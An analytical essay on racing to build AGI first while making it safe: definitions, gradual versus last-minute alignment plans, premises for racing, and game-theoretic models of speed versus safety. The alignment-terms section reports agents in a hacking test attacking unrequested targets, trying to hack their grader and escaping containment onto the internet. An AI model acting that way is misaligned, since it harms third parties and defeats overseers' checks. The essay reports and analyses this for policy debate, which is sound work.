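# Racing to Build AGI First and Making It Safe Along the Way

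## What a race-to-win strategy is

A race-to-win strategy is a plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any rival does, and to make it safe in time. People who hold this plan expect that somebody will build AGI whether or not they take part, and they would rather build it themselves. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to make AGI reliably safe, so they leave the main safety problems to be solved during development, or near its end, when AI begins to do most AI research.

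In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its own decision to build it "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

### The basic terms

AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. For example, a single system could both prepare a company's accounts and find the fault in a power station's control software. There is no agreed test for AGI. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its model Astra on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era". NDTV, which reported the remark, also mentioned researchers who warned that month that AGI could come in as few as three years, and the two claims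 are unlikely to both be right under one definition.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes a hypothetical model that designs a still more advanced AI. The design consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of code built on ideas far beyond the state of the art, and it comes with a purported method for keeping the new system safe. No human can check either the design or the safety method.

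Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Safeguards are measures that limit harm even if alignment is imperfect, such as security, containment, monitoring, testing and limits on use. Both failed in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Alignment failed in that agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Safeguards failed in that the agents found ways around the containment controls and onto the internet, as an explainer in Business Standard recounts. If either alignment or safeguards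 had held, the break-in would not have happened.

Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the research that improves AI. If AI systems tripled the pace of research, a year's worth of progress would take four months. This speedup comes from recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. OpenAI says, according to Business Standard, that full recursive self-improvement is not happening today, though its agents already complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Amodei thinks that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the early part of takeoff may already be under way.

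A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. At that distance, Chinese developers would match December's best American models around the following June or July. If both sides start to move three times as fast, a six-month lead lasts only two calendar months, so a lead that seems large enough before takeoff may be rather small during it.

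### Three versions of the plan

People who talk about getting there first and making it safe in time can mean quite different things by "in time".

In **gradual alignment**, developers solve alignment a little at a time, on successive models that are each somewhat more capable than the last. They study what goes wrong with each model, repair what they can and carry the methods forward. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as "building the technology carefully and making the right choices along the way". The choices include technical methods for shaping a model's behaviour, safeguards against misuse, and decisions about how fast to go. Anthropic would publish its methods and attract staff by its practices, and rivals would then copy both. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".

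Working gradually is attractive because developers learn from real systems. Amodei compares research on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas he finds current models an almost endless source of insight. But developers learn the most about dangerous AI from the models closest to being dangerous, which they build late, when mistakes are more serious and, in a race, there is less time to think about them.

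Amodei would object to calling Anthropic's approach a race-to-win strategy, because he denies that the Race to the Top is a hurry to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI. But in the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, says that his approach works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and frequent critic of the laboratories, accepts this admission. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. In Amodei's defence, Mowshowitz adds that the approach still works to some extent from behind, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and parts of its lead. But a company whose influence depends on being near the front has to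 keep up. The rest of the argument here concerns the company's conduct rather than its motive.

In one version of the strategy, a developer moves quickly until takeoff is close, then does the decisive safety work. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an essay by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, illustrates this with advice to an imagined developer called Magma. The advice changes once AI has made AI software research meaningfully faster, for instance more than three times as fast. Before that threshold, Magma should scale its capabilities aggressively and devote most of its safety resources to preparation, meaning raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI systems for safety research, and building extreme security. After the threshold, Magma might pursue a larger aim, such as reducing the amount of dangerous AI in the world, making safety easier for other developers, or making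 the world more resilient to unsafe AI.

A race-to-win strategy is based on the idea that future AI systems may be the most useful safety workers. A developer that builds them early, with its security in place and its research questions ready, can then use them to do a great deal of safety work in a short time, an approach called automated alignment research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar plan by asking when superintelligence should arrive if what counts is the good of people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His models include progress in safety, a discount on later benefits and differences in the quality of life. For many settings of these parameters, the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor,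 slow to berth". His argument is about timing, so it supports moving fast and then pausing but gives no reason to race against others. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. This warning applies more strongly to a racer, who would have to pause with rivals close behind.

Under gradual alignment, a developer who makes a mistake on one model may be able to correct it on the next. A developer who instead puts off most of the alignment work until the edge of takeoff has to recognise that point, have the safeguards ready when it comes, and then actually stop.

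**Everyone races and nobody has a worked-out plan.** This is less a strategy than a possible combined result of the strategies. [Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay](#) is the classic description.

He described the industry's best guess at a plan, which starts from the standard training method of the time. Human raters mark a model's answers as good or bad, and training makes answers like the good ones more likely. This method stops working once the raters can no longer judge the answers. Developers would therefore extend it as far as they could, then use smarter AI to help humans supervise, and finally get AGIs aligned just well enough to do alignment research "in crunchtime".

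Aschenbrenner granted that this might work and was probably the closest thing anyone had to a real plan, but he wanted a more ambitious one. He thought "improvise as we go along and cross our fingers" might do as a fallback, but not as the main plan. He expected that the evidence would not settle whether a superhuman system was safe, and that somebody would have to choose between gambling on it and possibly holding back a safe system, perhaps with China close behind. He considered alignment a solvable machine learning problem, but thought hardly anyone was working on it. He guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with 100,000 or more researchers in machine learning as a whole, and he counted about seven people on the relevant team at OpenAI, out of some 400 staff.

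Those head counts are out of date. At Anthropic alone, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 others are moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The complaint about planning holds up better. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Governments have a similar gap in planning. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

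A company can sincerely follow either the gradual or the fast version while the field as a whole looks like Aschenbrenner's description. Each developer's plan covers its own models but not what happens when several such plans run at once.

### Who is racing, and what they say about it

The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. The US government treats the contest as a national one. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump rejects calls for a slowdown and sees AI leadership as a competition with China.

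Beijing's role in the race is harder to determine. China proposes to regulate AI safety through duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, while its state media accuse Amodei of Cold War tactics, according to NDTV. John Rapley (2026) titled a commentary *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, and Qian argues that many American claims about China's AI advantage mistake ambitions for achievements. This uncertainty matters to the strategy because building AGI first is urgent only if someone else is also trying to build it.

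By early December 2026 the heads of several companies were asking for slower progress while their companies kept competing. Amodei wants "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him in September, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred that each laboratory set its own pace. On 30 November Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In that OpenAI statement they rejected a race with a sole winner but said that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally".

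The companies did compete. ABC News reported on 5 November, before the delay became public, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, UA.News reports.

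A company can want a slowdown and keep racing until it gets one without necessarily being hypocritical. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if both held back but neither dares to hold back alone.

### What has to go right

For the plan to end well, a racer needs seven things. Any one of them may look likely taken alone. If each had an 80 percent chance and the chances were independent, all seven would hold about one time in five. That figure is an illustration and nobody should use it as an estimate, because the conditions lean on one another: a long lead can make up for slow alignment work, and if alignment turns out to be easy, a short lead may do. Still, a good answer to one of these worries is not an answer to the others. In the order in which a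 racer would meet them:

1. Racing is worth its risk. The danger of letting a rival get there first has to outweigh the danger that racing itself adds.
2. Competition leaves room for safety. Staff, computing power and time that go to safety do not go to staying ahead, and a racer has to spend them anyway.
3. A lead exists and lasts. Without one, a developer that stops to fix a problem simply changes places with the developer behind it.
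4. Takeoff leaves enough time. Safety work that needs a year is of little use if the critical stretch takes two months.
5. Alignment work succeeds. Time helps only if researchers, human or artificial, can turn it into systems that do what people intend, and can tell that they have done so.
6. Safeguards are ready. Security and containment take long to build, and a racer needs them before the dangerous model exists.
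7. Someone slows down when needed. The leader has to give up some of its lead at the moment when the lead seems most valuable, probably on evidence that reasonable colleagues dispute.

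## The argument for racing and the case against it

The first of those seven conditions is that racing is worth its risk. People who think it is usually reason like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain great power over everyone else.
3. Some winners would be much worse than others.
4. A careful developer at the front makes the outcome safer.
5. So the careful developer should race.

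### Who holds which premise

The heads of the big laboratories hold the first premise, that somebody will build AGI soon. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), collects their statements. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI", and Hassabis thought human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". It matters more to a racer that somebody will build AGI than that it will happen soon. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own group, such as their company, had better be the one to build it.

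Aschenbrenner argues for the second and third premises in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* opens by warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and in it he writes that "whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage". President Trump put the second premise more briefly in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. On the fourth premise, they quote Aschenbrenner's view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. For example, a country twelve months ahead could spend six of them on alignment and still arrive first.

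The conclusion has official backing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

Aschenbrenner accepts all five steps, but the White House does not clearly accept the fourth. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Without the fourth step, there is still an argument for getting there first, but no reason to expect the result to be safe. It is also unclear which race politicians have in mind. Katzke and Futerman observed in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. A country can do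 that without a special effort to reach superintelligence.

Amodei's version from 2024 is the "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets ahead on powerful AI. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark's attack on the idea, quotes Amodei's description at length. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. More countries would join until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a superior opponent. In the best case, Amodei foresaw an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough, which makes the entente less demanding than plans that need permanent dominance.

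### Staying at the front to influence others

Amodei also has a second argument, the Race to the Top. It is easy to confuse with the argument for racing to win because both are reasons for a careful company to stay near the front. A company that races to win wants to be first because of what the winner can do. The Race to the Top is about influencing standards, which a company can do even if another gets to AGI first, as long as it is good enough that rivals pay attention.

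Recruiting, one of the channels Amodei had in mind, is a good test of this second argument. If talented researchers prefer a company that takes safety seriously, competitors that want to hire them have to take it more seriously too. This can work without anyone winning a race or any government passing a law.

The same example shows how this approach could make others race too, as Mowshowitz objects. Talented researchers join a company because it is careful, and some of them improve its models. A rival losing staff and customers may copy the company's safety practices, but it may also buy more chips and release models sooner.

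Amodei and Mowshowitz both accept that the two effects exist, so they disagree mostly about which is larger. Suppose the field would have needed forty months to reach AGI without Anthropic, and the extra competition cuts that to thirty. Safety researchers would then need to get a third more done per month to accomplish as much before AGI arrives. Those numbers are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to find out, since nobody can observe the field without Anthropic in it.

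Amodei holds both arguments, which is a problem because they also support different decisions when a model looks dangerous. Someone who races to win may lose the whole prize by stopping, while a company that wants influence gives up only some of it. A public delay may even set an example, as Anthropic's postponement of its training run might.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

The case for urgency depends on a rival already racing or starting soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count someone as racing if their main goal is to reach AGI faster than others. By that standard, they did not think in 2025 that states had begun racing. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers published their best models for anyone to download.

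Rendall and colleagues reach much the same view a year later. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or any sign in China's public statements or behavior that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Even the US government is inconsistent, since it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

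The best reply from those who favour racing is that this evidence concerns present intentions, which can change faster than capabilities. If the Chinese government changed its mind, it could build on the work of Chinese developers who are only six or seven months behind. It might also keep a serious programme secret. And the evidence is mostly about governments, whereas the American companies are plainly competing with one another.

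I think the critics have a stronger case when they argue that the first premise can be self-fulfilling. If Washington announces that it must win, Beijing has more reason to think it must race as well. Tegmark goes further and claims that an entente "virtually guarantees" a Chinese race. Even if he is right, American restraint would not necessarily lead to Chinese restraint, because Chinese companies would still want better models for commercial reasons. The underlying dispute is over how much a rival's decision depends on one's own.

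### What being first is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the second premise because they doubt that a realistic lead would give anyone decisive power. Katzke and Futerman instead grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then examine what follows from these assumptions.

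For the advantage to be decisive, they argue, superintelligence would have to increase military power too quickly for other states to keep up, and undermine nuclear deterrence so that the loser could no longer threaten to retaliate. But a nuclear-armed state that saw this coming would regard it as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

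They see three ways in which the leader could avoid a serious risk of war, and they think each fails:

- The rival may not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then the rival is not racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- The leader may keep the project secret. This is unlikely to work, because other states can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
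- The rival may think it has a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Spying makes matters worse. Rivals keep pace with little effort if they can steal the leader's models, and they have more reason to attack if they cannot.

It's an elegant argument, but I doubt that the first option fails as completely as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Leaders can believe in superintelligence enough to spend heavily on it without believing in it enough to bomb a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, expect this because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and because it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless computing. They add that this could change if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves,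 and that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

They also describe ways a war could start without a deliberate attack on a data centre. A race could encourage armies to automate decisions and leave less time to think in a crisis. And since nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, each side might expect to win a war against the other.

A racer could claim that the winner gets only a smaller prize, such as the temporary advantage that Amodei has in mind. A smaller prize makes a preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the case for taking large risks to be first. The second premise gives a stronger reason to race when the prize is bigger, but a bigger prize also gives the loser more reason to interfere.

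### How much worse is the wrong winner?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the third premise. A government that cares only about its own security will fear any rival with decisive power, whatever that rival's values. A moral argument for racing has a stronger requirement, that the world as a whole be much better off if the right side wins. Amodei and Aschenbrenner appeal to democracy, so they need the moral version.

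The critics do not generally deny that democracies are better. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup far more likely. A race would increase this risk because the developers would have to work quickly and in secret. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, arguing that an American monopoly might prevent foreign dictators from ruling the world but empower domestic ones.

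Supporters of racing can answer that some chance of a free society is still better than none. Courts, elections and competing companies are imperfect checks on an American project, but a one-party state lacks most of them. This reply seems right, but it leaves a smaller difference between the possible winners, and so less reason to accept extra danger to influence who wins.

How much danger is worth accepting also depends on what one fears most. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that chance. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", discussed in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, expresses the opposite judgement. The third premise will persuade someone who thinks lasting tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction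 and much more likely. But someone who thinks that whoever builds superintelligence will probably lose control of it will care much less who builds it.

### Does a careful leader make things safer?

Tegmark belongs to the second group. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the entente a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argues that humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so scaling quickly will probably produce AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also take loss of control seriously, but predict it will not happen to them.

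This dispute depends on the fourth premise. If racers can build AGI in a contained laboratory and test it properly before they release it, winning is not suicide. Tegmark's evidence that they can't is partly his own research group's experience and partly the absence of a published plan for controlling an AGI that combines language models with tools and other software. He challenged his opponents to produce one. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't establish that careful researchers would fail, and the field has learned a good deal from new models since 2024. But the Hugging Face break-in happened at one of the leading companies, during a test, which is a reason to doubt that containment can be relied on.

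Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need a weaker claim than Tegmark's. They don't predict that alignment will fail. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned AGI takes power.
- Somebody uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival's AGI.
- Successive disruptions weaken institutions until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems, even though each system does what its users want.

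Alignment directly removes only the first danger. An aligned AGI might help with the others, but they also require laws, treaties and institutional changes. These take time and public discussion, and a race leaves less of both.

Critics of racing also argue that it undermines the technical safety work that racers rely on. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous. This is useful mainly if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and a racer has strong reasons not to stop. A race that doubles the pace of development also halves the time researchers have with each generation of models, for example from twelve months to six. To make up for this, a racer would have to get twice as much safety work done each month.

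Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow extremely fast around the level of superintelligence. At that speed, methods that controlled one system may fail on a much stronger one, and developers would have little time to invent replacements. So a racer who counts on such an advantage should also expect control to be unusually difficult.

The best reply from those who favor racing is that a careful leader can move quickly through the harmless generations of AI, then use its lead to slow down for the dangerous ones. The total time is shorter, but more of it is spent on the dangerous generations. This answers the argument about halving, which assumes that development speeds up equally at every stage.

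But the argument works only if the leader is careful enough to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen as Aschenbrenner hoped, with Washington using its lead to oversee an international safety regime. They object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to want the regime, and they do not see that concern in the present administration.

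The fourth premise matters less than it first appears, because nobody benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A country that discovers how to align AI therefore has a reason to tell everyone, whatever its position in the race. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Good alignment research can thus help even if the careful developer does not win, although a careless winner might still ignore it.

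### From the premises to the race

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that one should race, because racing may change what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a simple game in which each of two sides either races or holds back. They start with values that reflect the racers' own view and revise them as their argument proceeds. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side.

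| Outcome for one side | Racers' view | With the dangers added | With a less certain prize | With cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ranking of the numbers matters. In the first column, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the second column, a race is more harmful for everyone, but racing is still the better choice for each side.

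From the third column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Strictly speaking they are right, because racing and restraint are now equally good if the rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize are therefore not enough to make their case against racing. That case also depends on the last column, where cooperation, perhaps supported by deterrence, makes mutual restraint more valuable than winning alone.

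At that point each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*p* in the last column and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided values, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind. Their values lower the threshold to one ninth. These thresholds are only as exact as the values behind them, but they show why the critics want to build trust rather than ask anyone for a sacrifice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

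The best case for racing I can find in these debates is an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. A government with those beliefs will go ahead because the risk is lower, even if it is not reckless and accepts that the danger is real.

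The critics can change the answer by changing either number. Racing becomes the worse choice if haste raises the risk of losing control from 10 to 25 percent, or if American restraint, backed by inspections, lowers the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 percent. The first change concerns the premise that a careful leader makes things safer, and the second the premise that somebody will build AGI anyway. Nobody knows either number, and I suspect most of the disagreement between racers and their critics is about them.

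Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They consider this scenario unrealistic because no state is certain to race and each can influence the others. That seems fair for states, but a single company is in a harder position. It has several competitors that are already racing, and its own restraint may not change their plans much. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a national race than against one company's decision to stay near the front. That company still has to show that its presence improves its competitors' safety more than it speeds them up.

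## How competition affects investment in safety

Even if racing to build AGI is worth the risk, the time a developer spends on safety reduces its lead. How much time it can spend without falling behind depends mostly on how close its rivals are and how badly they want to win.

### How much safety a leader can afford

The classic model of the trade-off between speed and safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

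Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. A government that considers a rival's dominance as bad as losing control of AI has an enmity of 1.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The second team reasons as follows:

1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe AI.
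2. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − *D*.
3. Overtaking pays if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. If it takes more precautions than that, the second team will win by taking fewer.

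With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60 percent. At that level, the second team expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it holds back and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it lowers its safety to overtake, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the leader's safety level as the lead divided by enmity, and the two percentages follow from that formula.

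The teams could reach this point in small steps. With an enmity of 1, a leader might begin at a safety level of 0.6. Its rival overtakes by dropping to 0.39, the leader responds by dropping to 0.58, the rival drops to 0.37, and so on until the rival has no safety left to cut. Neither team has to be reckless for this to happen, because a leader that insisted on more safety would lose to a team with less. Racers say the same about their own position.

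A lead of 0.2 in this model is a fifth of the time that complete precautions would take. For example, a developer six months ahead would have a lead of 0.2 if complete precautions took 30 months, but would have time for all of them if they took five months. These durations are hypothetical, and nobody knows how long complete precautions would take for AGI. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can therefore accept the whole model and still expect a careful leader to have enough time.

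### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk across possible team capabilities, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting, because a weak team can't make up a big gap by dropping its precautions. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

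| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, it is more likely that one is close behind the leader. More surprisingly, knowing where rivals stand can make a team less cautious. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that taking precautions may make it lose the race, while a team that doesn't know its position has little reason to take risks.

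Both findings have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the risk can be lower if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

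The information finding also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better performance only raises the chance of winning. How much it does so depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent of the time when it is 20.

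In one model of a technology race, states that learn they are far apart in capability feel less pressure to cut precautions, while states that learn they are close cut them. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead is enough to win. Open information therefore usually makes a race safer than private information does. AI companies publish test scores and hire each other's staff, so they know roughly where they stand. This makes their race safer if luck still plays a large part in who wins, but more dangerous if takeoff turns a few weeks' lead into victory.

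Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more compared with the winner's. Dropping that assumption seems closer to reality, where a company in second or third place also runs powerful systems.

### When fear of disaster changes the game

A racer may also face a simpler choice, between racing and slowing down. The table gives an illustrative value of each outcome to one side. Being the only side to race is worth 0.95 if nothing goes wrong, so it is worth 0.76 with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and 0.665 with a 30 percent risk.

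| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side slows** | 0.675 | 0.375 |
| **This side races** | 0.76 at 20% risk, 0.665 at 30% risk | 0.56 |

At a 20 percent risk, this is again a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides race and get 0.56 each, although each would get 0.675 if both slowed down.

Once the risk rises above about 29 percent, a side whose rival slows down does better by slowing down too, though only slightly better at 30 percent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to leave and chase a hare. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure.

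But mutual restraint can be unlikely even when it is stable. At a 30 percent risk, a side that slows down gains only 0.01 compared with racing if its rival also slows down, and loses 0.185 if its rival races. It should therefore slow down only if it is about 95 percent sure that its rival will too. The thresholds in the earlier games, one third and one ninth, were much lower because cooperation was worth much more in those games. In this table, the risk of racing alone would have to reach about 48 percent before a side should slow down given even odds that its rival will.

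More fear should also lower the value of both sides racing, which stays at 0.56 in the table. If that value fell below 0.375, each side would do best to slow down, regardless of what its rival did.

Roussel and colleagues get a similar range of outcomes from a model in which one state is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning safely. States race if they have little fear of catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level, and both pause if they fear it enough. In between, a joint pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to get ahead. A smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,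 which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't discourage racing if a disaster would harm every player equally, whichever of them caused it. A player choosing between deploying first and letting a rival do so faces the same potential harm either way, so only the prize for winning affects the choice. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off overall.

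People disagree about what restraint achieves in a race to build AGI. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month anyway, a developer that holds back loses the benefits of being first without preventing the danger. But holding back can reduce the risk if it leads the rival to hold back too, or gives researchers time to make the system safer. Warnings about AI are therefore more likely to slow a race if each side also believes that its own restraint makes a difference.

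### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

The players in all these games choose only once, but real developers can wait, learn and choose again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes this option. Two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The technology is perfectly safe at the third level. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

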